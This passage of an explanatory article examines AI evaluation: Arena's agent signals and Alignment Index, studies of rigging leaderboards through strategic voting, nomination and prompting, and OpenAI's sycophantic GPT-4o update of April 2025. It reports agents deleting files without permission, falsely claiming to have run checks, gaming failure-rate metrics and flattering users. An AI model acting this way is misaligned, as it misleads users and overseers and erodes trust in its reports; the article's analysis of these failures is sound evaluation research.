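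The Bash recovery signal had the same defect. (Bash is a program for running text commands.) A model that never made a failed call got no credit, and any successful command after a failure counted as a recovery, even if an agent failed to install a program and then just listed the files in a folder. On 12 October Arena replaced the signal with Bash Reliability, which measures failures per command and uses a language model to judge whether a failure was the agent's fault. Many models changed position in the ranking after the switch.

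The new version is better, but a developer could still train against it. An agent that makes two errors in ten commands has a failure rate of 20%. If it splits the same work into 40 trivial commands and makes the same two errors, the rate falls to 5%. Training that rewards a low rate could lead to this without anyone intending it. Arena says it will retire signals that stop being useful and add new ones. Its help page on Agent Mode now lists four: task completion, praise and complaint, steerability, and Bash reliability.

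### The Arena Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced the Arena Alignment Index, which doesn't depend on whether users were pleased. It counts three kinds of failure in real agent sessions: unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena found agents that deleted files without permission and agents that claimed to have run checks they had never performed. It compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring, and newer generations did better than older ones.

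The index addresses the problem more fully than style control does. Style control is meant to remove from votes what voters shouldn't have rewarded, while the index tests for particular kinds of harm, including some that the user may never discover. An agent that bluffs can raise its approval rate while lowering its score on the index, so a developer who watched only approval would see an improvement.

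The number of sessions limits how precisely the index can rank models. With 90,000 sessions and 27 models, each model averages about 3,300. A model that deceives users in 1% of its sessions would do so in about 33 of them, and the margin of error around that rate spans roughly 0.7% to 1.3%. Readers could be confident about which of two models was more honest only if their rates differed quite a lot.

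Arena also has a commercial interest in the index. It announced the index together with a $200 million investment that valued the company at $3.1 billion. This is not evidence against the results, but outside researchers should be able to check a sample of the sessions before companies begin to advertise their scores.

Developers would then optimise for those scores too. A developer can reduce deceptive completions by training an agent to admit when it hasn't finished. But if training penalises only the false reports that someone detects, it may also favour an agent whose false reports are harder to catch, and both agents would score better on the index. An agent could avoid unauthorised deletions by asking permission before it touches any file, but a user who has to approve 200 requests in an afternoon will soon approve them without reading.

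## Changing a ranking by changing votes or entrants

So far, developers have improved their Arena rankings by changing a model or choosing which version to publish. A model can also climb the ranking without any change to the model or the votes on it. Arena calculates all the scores together, so votes on rival models and the arrival of new ones can change a model's rank.

### Why votes on other models matter

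Suppose that three models, A, B and C, have met in pairs, with 100 votes on each pair.

| | Original votes | After 11 votes move from B to C |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| A against C | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| B against C | 70–30 | 59–41 |
| Total wins for A | 110 | 110 |
| Total wins for B | 120 | 109 |
| Total wins for C | 70 | 81 |

The Bradley-Terry formula sets the models' strengths so that each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair has the same number of votes, the model with the most wins therefore gets the highest score. B starts about 24 points ahead of A, although the two tied in direct comparisons. If 11 of the people who preferred B to C had voted for C instead, A would lead B by 110 wins to 109, even though no votes involving A had changed.

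The votes on C help to compare A and B. If the formula is right, two equally strong models should do equally well against C, so B's better record against C suggests that B is stronger and was slightly unlucky against A. Ignoring the battles between B and C would discard a third of the evidence. But counting them also gives anyone who wants A to win a reason to vote for C over B, whatever they think of the answers.

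The Borda count, an election rule that asks voters to rank all the candidates, has the same problem. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets three points, the second two and the third one. A voter who likes A best and B almost as much can help A by ranking B last, behind a candidate nobody wants. A's supporters can also nominate an extra candidate who is similar to A but slightly worse. Voters who prefer A to B will then tend to put the newcomer between them, which widens A's lead over B on those ballots, while voters who prefer B will put the newcomer below both, which leaves the gap unchanged.

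An earlier mathematical result showed that the Bradley-Terry model implicitly ranks by the Borda count. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, therefore suspected that leaderboards like Arena would share the Borda count's weaknesses. Total wins don't determine Arena's ranking as they do in the example, because Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, but a model's place still depends on how its rivals do against the other models.

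### Three attacks on 100,000 archived votes

Fleisig and colleagues tested three kinds of manipulation on a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models.

| Method | What the simulation added | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Up to 10,000 dishonest votes, about 10% of the total | 20 places |
| Strategic nomination | Up to 10 copies of another model | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | Up to 10,000 battles on a favourable kind of prompt | 15 places |
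| Nomination and prompting together | Both of the above | 45 places |

In strategic voting, people vote for whichever answer will help their chosen model's rank rather than for the better answer. Twenty-three of the 55 models could rise more than ten places this way. Many could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 votes. Models close to the top were harder to move, partly because they had been in more battles. The best predictor of a large gain was the number of competitors rated up to 50 points above the chosen model.

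Strategic nomination can change a ranking even if every vote is honest. Suppose someone adds a fourth model, D, to the original example. A beats D by 70 votes to 30, while B beats it by only 55 to 45. A now has 180 wins and B has 175, so A takes the lead. D need not resemble A, unlike the copies of a developer's own model that Hays and colleagues studied.

For each model, Fleisig and colleagues looked for the competitor whose copies would raise its rank the most, assuming that every copy would get the same results as the original. Most of the gains were between one and seven places, although one model rose from 19th to fourth. In practice, Arena would have to accept ten copies, and they would not perform identically in every battle.

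New models can affect their competitors' ranks without anyone intending it. When the researchers removed one family of models at a time from the real data, some of the other models moved by up to four places. Removing the same number of battles at random could explain only part of this movement.

In strategic prompting, a model's supporters choose questions that suit it and then vote honestly. Prompts in Hungarian moved Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th, and prompts in Scots moved Microsoft's Phi-3-medium from 46th to 32nd. A similar effect could occur without any strategic intent if, say, a chatbot became popular in Hungary and its users started visiting Arena. The extra prompts can also distort later tests, because researchers reuse Arena's prompts, as they did to build ArenaHard.

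Luck may have contributed to these gains. From the languages with at least 20 battles, the researchers picked the one in which the model ranked highest and added copies of existing battles in that language. A model that had won 14 of 20 battles in Scots would keep winning 70% in the simulation, but might win only half if people asked new questions. The gains also tended to be larger when the chosen language had fewer battles, as we would expect if some of the models' apparent strengths were due to chance. But models still gained up to 14 places when the researchers grouped prompts by traits such as creativity and mathematics, so rare languages don't fully explain the gains.

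The gain of 45 places came from adding copies of another model and then adding favourable prompts, with no dishonest votes. It is an extreme case, since only nine models rose more than ten places under this combination.

For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try to change any model's ranking on the live site. Their main results for strategic voting assume that the attacker knows which models wrote the answers, and in the simulation nobody intervenes when thousands of suspicious votes arrive. The archived data also contain far fewer votes than Arena's text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million. In further simulations, the number of votes needed for a given gain grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Increasing the text leaderboard's vote total by 10% would take more than 500,000 votes. The leaderboards for programming and web search are closer in size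 to the test data, so they are easier targets.

### Removing two votes out of 57,477

A few votes can decide first place even when nobody is trying to rig the result. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), from MIT and IBM, looked for the fewest votes they could remove from a set of 57,477 to change the leader. Removing two made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. Both votes were losses by the same version to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

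Testing the effect of removing every possible pair of votes would have taken about 1.65 billion recalculations. Huang and colleagues instead estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores to check the new order. Their method may miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the ranking, but the recalculation confirms the changes it reports.

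Unexpected losses lower a model's rating the most. If a model is expected to beat a weak opponent 95% of the time, losing to it leaves the model 0.95 wins below expectation, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent. But two losses to the weak opponent would lower the rating of a model with 5,000 battles by only about a third of a point. They could decide first place only because the top two models had almost identical ratings.

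The result is evidence that the ranking is fragile, but not that anyone rigged it. Huang and colleagues chose which two votes to remove after seeing all the others, and an ordinary attacker can't delete other people's votes. There is also no sign that the two voters were dishonest. Their choices were unusual according to a language model used as a judge, but an unusual preference can be sincere. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention.

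Removing votes at random had much less effect. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed first in 97% of trials.

One of Arena's ranking methods places a model below another only if their margins of error do not overlap, so several models can share first place. Even under this method, removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place. Under any rule with a cut-off, some models will be close to the cut-off, and a few votes can move them across it.

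Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games was also enough to change the top team in a historical NBA ranking. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was the most stable AI ranking that Huang and colleagues tested. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 human judgements. The researchers think the questions and judges may explain its stability, but MT-bench also compared only six models, so wider gaps between them may have helped.

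Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the analysis to reversed and added votes. On the Arena data, reversing three votes or adding nine changed the leader. They report that changing the leader by removing votes took five removals, while Huang and colleagues needed only two. On Arena's web-development leaderboard, they needed 179 removals and Huang and colleagues needed 18. These counts depend on how researchers search for influential votes, so they are best read as upper limits on the number needed.

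A lead that exceeds the margins of error is much harder to reverse. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that moving a lower-ranked model above a higher-ranked one, with no overlap between their margins of error, took on average about 13 times as many changes as swapping their scores. Randomly chosen changes barely affected the overall order.

### What it would cost to rig the votes

An attacker on the live site would have to add votes, and most battles don't include the model they want to promote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers from Google and four universities working with Arena's developers, estimates how much effort this would take. The simulated attacker recognises the model 95% of the time, votes for it whenever it seems to be in the battle, and otherwise leaves without voting.

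| Starting rank | Dishonest votes needed to reach first place | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 4 | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| 5 | 3,127 | 206,000 |

For the model in second place, the attacker sends about 65 prompts for every vote. If each account could start 100 battles a day, 15 accounts would need a month to send 45,000 prompts. That would put off most hobbyists, but a company that expected first place to attract customers or investors could easily do it.

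*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the waste by having the attacker also vote in battles between other models, like the voters who moved from B to C in the example. In simulations on about 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of new votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. In one demonstration, Microsoft's Phi-3-small rose 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary new votes had moved it only one place. However, this method requires the attacker to recognise every model, not just the one being promoted.

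### Arena's safeguards

Both teams warned Arena in the summer and autumn of 2024, before publishing their results. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Arena already blocked bots, limited the rate of requests and looked for malicious users. By January 2025 it was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test to tell people from bots. That paper's researchers concluded that these defences would make an attack substantially more expensive. Min and colleagues, who tested several defences of their own, were more cautious and called for continued work on stronger ones.

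In a note published with the January 2025 study, Arena said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. No documented case of vote rigging on a live AI leaderboard appears to have become public since. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because dishonest votes are hard to spot when an attacker spreads them across many accounts or mixes them with honest ones. Outsiders can look for fragile leads in the fraction of data Arena releases, but they can't search the unreleased votes for signs of coordination.

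Fleisig and colleagues suggest requiring verified accounts and flagging voters whose choices keep helping the same model. An honest voter's choices should help a given model in some battles and hurt it in others. Arena could also limit how many battles people can view without voting, which would make it harder to wait for a particular model to appear.

These measures would do little against strategic prompting, where a person may sincerely prefer every answer they vote for. Fleisig and colleagues propose grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that thousands of extra questions in Hungarian could not dominate the ranking. But equal weights could make small groups more attractive to attackers. If 20 battles in Scots counted as much as a million in English, adding 20 more in Scots could affect the ranking far more than it would now. A leaderboard would need to combine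 small groups or limit their weight.

Fleisig and colleagues know of no existing protection against strategic nomination either. Arena requires listed models to be publicly available, so entering copies takes more effort, but its April 2026 policy sets no limit on the number of similar models. Such a limit would be the simplest defence, although Arena would have to decide when two models are too similar. A strict limit could also exclude real improvements, since developers often release models that differ only slightly from their previous ones.

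The researchers also tested a scoring change based on the version of the Borda count used in Nauru's elections. A voter's first choice gets one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. If an extra candidate pushes a rival from tenth place to 11th, the rival loses less than a hundredth of a point. Political scientists have documented strategic voting and nomination in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections, and found that the same tactics seem far less effective in Nauru.

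For the leaderboard, Fleisig and colleagues gave more weight to wins by highly ranked models. The version they preferred cut the largest gain through strategic nomination from 15 places to eight. However, the average model's best gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, and applying the new weights at full strength raised it to 4.39. The change makes very large jumps less likely but does not prevent small ones, which can be enough to move a model from second place to first.

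## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Outsiders can read at least some of the votes behind an Arena score, but OpenAI keeps most ChatGPT users' reactions private. After an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI published two explanations. Much of the rest of the public evidence comes from journalists' interviews with OpenAI staff.

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April list better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin (2025) reported that OpenAI gave no new test results because it found the improvements hard to quantify.

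Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was praising them excessively and calling them geniuses. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

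By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account of the episode.

### Adding thumbs data to the reward

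OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals that measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI doesn't explain what the primary signal measures or how much weight each signal gets.

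In the simplest version, the total reward is a weighted sum:

R = w_p × P + w_t × T

P is an answer's rating on the primary signal, T is its rating on the thumbs signal, and w_p and w_t are the weights. Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into the cereal café. An accurate answer explains why it would probably fail, and a flattering one calls the idea bold. Using invented scores, the accurate answer gets 0.80 on the primary signal and 0.60 on thumbs, while the flattering one gets 0.60 and 0.75.

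| Thumbs weight (primary weight = 1) | Accurate answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.10 |

The accurate answer scores 0.20 higher than the flattering one on the primary signal and 0.15 lower on thumbs feedback. The flattering answer therefore gets the higher combined score when the thumbs weight is more than 1.33 times the primary weight (0.15 × w_t > 0.20 × w_p).

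A small change in the reward weights can have a large effect on behaviour. Training keeps making the higher-scoring kind of answer more likely, so even a tiny lead in score can eventually make flattery the usual reply, unless the developer limits how far training can change the model. In the example, accuracy would still score higher if the thumbs weight rose from 1.2 to 1.3, but flattery would score higher at 1.4.

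The thumbs signal doesn't have to do harm. An answer that is honest about the café and kind to its would-be owner might score 0.78 and 0.70. It would beat both other answers at equal weights, and flattery would overtake it only at a thumbs weight above 3.6. If the model finds answers like this, it can learn tact from the thumbs signal. OpenAI also says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

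### Why the update passed its tests

Before releasing a new version of ChatGPT, OpenAI runs offline tests on fixed sets of prompts, as well as separate safety tests. Experienced staff also try the model out by hand in what they call "vibe checks", and a small number of users get the new version in an A/B test.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, but sycophancy can also harm users who ask innocent questions. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. A sycophancy test would have been feasible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

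The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update because of the users' positive reactions, and now calls that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test relied partly on the same kind of ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If the model had learned to win approval by flattering users, it would pass the test because of that flattery.

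Harmful answers can also raise an approval rate. Suppose 90% of conversations are routine, and a warmer tone raises their approval rate from 70% to 73%. In the other 10%, people want support for a bad decision, and flattery raises approval from 50% to 70%. Overall approval then rises 4.7 points, from 68% to 72.7%, and 2 of those points come from encouraging bad decisions. A larger A/B test would measure the gain more precisely, but it wouldn't show that part of it came from harmful answers.

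These numbers are invented too, but OpenAI acknowledges that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect the problem. Only OpenAI's vibe checks pointed towards it, and Willison took the company's description of them as further evidence that the AI industry "runs on 'vibes'".

Accounts differ on what the testers were looking for. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary of the case, OpenAI told them to focus on tone and style. OpenAI itself says only that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing.

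### The candidate called HH

The New York Times published its investigation in November 2025, after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four unnamed employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

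OpenAI's two accounts don't mention HH or its return rate, although "usage patterns" could include how often people come back. The article doesn't say how large HH's lead was. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on the record that OpenAI had been tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use since early 2023. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said OpenAI also tracks return visits and treats them as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful.

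If the four employees are right, the process could have favoured flattery twice, first in training, where the thumbs signal rewarded it, and then in the A/B test, where flattering candidates had a better chance of being selected. As in the earlier example of ten candidates, choosing the most popular one would have favoured whatever made it popular, whether that was quality or charm. The tests of intelligence and safety had already removed the weaker candidates but couldn't remove the sycophantic ones.

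The employees also described the vibe check more specifically than OpenAI did. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

This is hard to square with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged, though both could be true if the Slack discussion was separate from the formal test reports. OpenAI does say that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But if the team was discussing HH's sycophancy before the launch, as the article's order of events suggests, some staff had identified the problem quite precisely. The failure would then lie more in how much weight the company gave its own experts than in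 detecting the problem.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the A/B testers liked HH but that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated it. People who complain online are not a random sample, so the average user may still have liked HH when OpenAI withdrew it. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the approval or return rates for those few days. If those rates stayed high, OpenAI withdrew HH despite good results on its metrics.

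### How much was due to the thumbs signal?

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. In its first account, OpenAI likewise blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, it was more cautious, listing the training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of several changes that may have contributed, along with changes to memory and fresher training data.

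OpenAI tests many small changes separately before combining them in one update. Suppose the primary signal favours the accurate answer over the flattering one by 0.20. The thumbs signal shifts the total reward towards the flattering answer by 0.15, and another change shifts it by 0.10. With either change alone, the accurate answer still scores higher, but with both, the flattering answer wins by 0.05. A developer could test each change, see no sycophancy, and still get a sycophantic model by combining them. This fits OpenAI's statement that each change "had looked beneficial individually".

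ChatGPT's memory could also contribute to sycophancy. It stores facts about a user for use in later conversations, and those facts may indicate which beliefs the user would like confirmed. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but reports no evidence that it does so broadly.

A stronger reason to doubt that the April thumbs signal explains all of the sycophancy is that the version OpenAI restored may also have been sycophantic. OpenAI had released this version, which staff called GG, in late March. OpenAI described its behaviour as "more balanced", but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates. They report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

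In March, a month before HH, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The signal added in April can't have caused those emails. Earlier versions may also have learned from users' thumbs ratings, since OpenAI presented this data as part of its usual method in its first account and described the April signal as "additional" in its second.

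GG had also done well on Arena. Willison noted in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that the late-March version, apparently GG, had just reached second place, behind Gemini 2.5. Flattery may not have put it there, since OpenAI's notes for the March update also claimed better programming and more concise answers, and the weights that LMArena estimated for positive tone that spring were small. But if Altman was right about GG, its high Arena rank didn't reveal the problem either.

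The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was fully released for only a few days, so it probably played no part in most of them. Many lasted weeks or months, and some involved people who were talking to the chatbot daily in the summer. These cases are better evidence of a wider problem with ChatGPT than of harm from this update.

OpenAI published its second account four days after beginning the rollback and called its explanation an "early assessment". The account omits the weights of the reward signals and the size, length and results of the A/B test. OpenAI also had an interest in presenting the episode as a technical mistake rather than a consequence of pursuing growth. But its admission that it overrode its own testers is easier to believe because it is embarrassing.

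OpenAI could separate the causes by retraining the April update several times, leaving out a different change each time, and measuring how sycophantic each version became. Neither account includes such a comparison. Researchers outside the company have since run controlled experiments on training models for approval, but they can't recreate the update without OpenAI's data and settings.

### Promised changes and later test results

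OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to the release process, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

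In its first account, OpenAI had proposed giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This might catch flattery that people soon tire of, but satisfaction is still a proxy, because someone may be happy for months with a chatbot that supports a bad decision. Outside experts quoted by Fortune (2025) thought the problem had no easy fix and affected the whole industry.

In August 2025 OpenAI published sycophancy scores for its next main model in the *GPT-5 System Card*, a report on the model's safety tests. The scores come from a fixed set of messages that resemble real conversations and could draw out a bad response.

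| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version at the time | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, thinking version | 0.040 |

The fast version's score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less among paying users. The similar results make it less likely that the improvement was limited to the test prompts. But OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so the A/B figures don't show how many conversations changed. If one answer in ten had been sycophantic, about three in a hundred still would be, but if the rate had been one in a thousand, the change would affect very few conversations. The comparison also doesn't show how sycophantic HH was, since OpenAI had withdrawn it months earlier.

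OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. This is a sensible way to counteract users' liking for flattery, but it makes the score also a target. If OpenAI scored the training and test answers with the same method, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the sycophancy that method detects, such as open praise, while still agreeing with users in subtler ways. The lower rate in live conversations would not rule this out if OpenAI measured it the same way. An outside test with its own definition of sycophancy would be a better check.

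A dispute later that month showed how much measures of sycophancy depend on its definition. After users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier" and said that its internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". The announcement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, promised small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start", "not flattery". Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that OpenAI hadn't explained how praising people's questions differed from sycophancy. One critic had complained about similar openings in the experimental Maverick's answers. If a test counts only false or excessive praise, a model can say "Good question" to everyone without raising its sycophancy score.

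OpenAI has since begun testing new models for a related problem, emotional reliance, meaning answers that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. In October 2025 it also updated GPT-5 after working with more than 170 mental health experts, and its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced undesirable responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

The next model, GPT-5.1, did slightly worse on that test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares three versions of the fast model on emotional reliance, but contains no sycophancy score. The August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 68.8% of the test conversations, the October version in 98.6%, and GPT-5.1, in November, in 94.5%. OpenAI had chosen the conversations to be difficult, and unacceptable answers are much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI described GPT-5.1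 as "more conversational", but it is unclear whether that style caused the lower score.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 anyway and promised further improvements. This doesn't necessarily break its earlier promise to treat behaviour as a reason to block a launch, since the model was still far better than the August version. But under that earlier promise, OpenAI decides how large a decline is acceptable.

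For GPT-5.1, OpenAI also used its A/B tests to look for undesirable responses, which addresses one weakness of the April test. Such responses are rare, so increases are hard to detect. If they occurred once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 100,000 from each version would contain about ten. An increase to 15 could easily be due to chance, but a real increase of that size across all of ChatGPT's users would affect many people. OpenAI acknowledges the wide margins of error and continues measuring after launch.

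OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better on a test of emotional reliance than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test uses long conversations in which a simulated user responds to the model, and it checks every answer instead of only the last, so it is better suited to catching problems that build up gradually. But emotional reliance is only part of the problem, because a chatbot could encourage a lonely user to see friends more often and still praise their bad business idea.

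## How usage figures and rankings shape product decisions

Three months after withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI rejected time spent and clicks as measures of ChatGPT's success in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025). The company wrote that it cared more about whether people had done what they came for, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. ChatGPT also began to suggest breaks during long sessions.

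OpenAI still treats daily, weekly and monthly return visits as a sign of usefulness. Someone who settles a tax question in one visit and comes back the following spring has had the experience OpenAI describes, yet counts as a lost user in the daily and weekly figures. OpenAI doesn't explain how it finds out whether people did what they came for. This is much harder to measure than return visits because the company would have to ask users afterwards or judge their conversations.

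### GPT-4o's return and retirement

On 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The technology newsletter Platformer considered the new models clearly superior at coding, creative writing and other tasks, but many users wanted GPT-4o back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Altman later admitted that the company had botched the launch, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*.

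When OpenAI (2026) later announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said it had brought the model back because some Plus and Pro subscribers had told it that they needed more time to move their creative work to the new model and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Complaints therefore had a documented role in the decision. OpenAI may also have seen subscribers cancel, but it hasn't published cancellation figures, and it reversed the removal within a day, which left little time to measure retention.

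In a post from August 2025 that Willison reproduces, Altman said that Plus users could keep GPT-4o and that OpenAI would "watch usage as we think about how long to offer legacy models for". OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The company gave two reasons: it had improved the personality of its newer models, and only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. It didn't mention sycophancy, although GPT-4o had become known for flattering people.

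The figure of 0.1% probably understates demand. OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying users, so if the percentage covers all users, it includes many who couldn't choose the model. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

Usage also depends on what a company makes easy. GPT-5 could switch automatically to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Previously, users had to pick one from a menu. Altman said that after the launch, the share of free users who used reasoning models each day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%. Willison took this as a sign of how few people had ever used the menu. People's tastes can't have changed that much in a few days. By the same reasoning, the low figure for GPT-4o shows that few people still went out of their way to use it, but not that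 everyone else preferred GPT-5.2, the newer model most people were using by then.

A usage share also doesn't show how much the remaining users cared. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to recreate the model for themselves. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to software developers (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Strong attachment could mean that GPT-4o was unusually good for these people or that they had come to depend on it, and either would produce the same daily visits.

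### The target for daily users

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees who could read OpenAI's internal messages told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with several goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI hasn't published the memo, so the target is known only from reporting.

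This doesn't strictly contradict the August statement, which had rejected time spent and clicks but not return visits. But paying attention to a figure is different from giving staff a deadline to raise it. The number of daily users can also rise in two quite different ways. Suppose that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, as the Times reported, and that each of them uses it on an average of three days a week, which is an invented figure. On a typical day it then has

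800 million × 3/7 ≈ 343 million users

and a 5% increase would bring that to 360 million. OpenAI could reach the target by attracting 40 million new weekly users with the same habits. It could also do so by getting its existing users to come on 3.15 days a week instead of three, or about one extra day every seven weeks. People would hardly notice such a small change in their own behaviour. They might come back for a useful new feature, or because the chatbot had become harder to leave alone, and the daily total would be the same.

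OpenAI already had evidence that heavy use and well-being don't always go together. With researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for a month. The people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used it most. Lonely people may spend more time with a chatbot, so this doesn't show that heavy use harmed anyone. But it does mean a company can't assume its most frequent users are the ones it helps most.

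A daily total can also hide problems that affect few people. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 800 million people, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million. Both groups are small compared with the 17 million extra daily users in the example, so OpenAI could reach its target even if both doubled in size.

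The target's effects are less clear. In the same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. OpenAI says that feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1, the more conversational model it released in November. The timing makes it plausible that the target for daily users also influenced the new model, but this does not appear in any published account.

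### The "code red" and user signals

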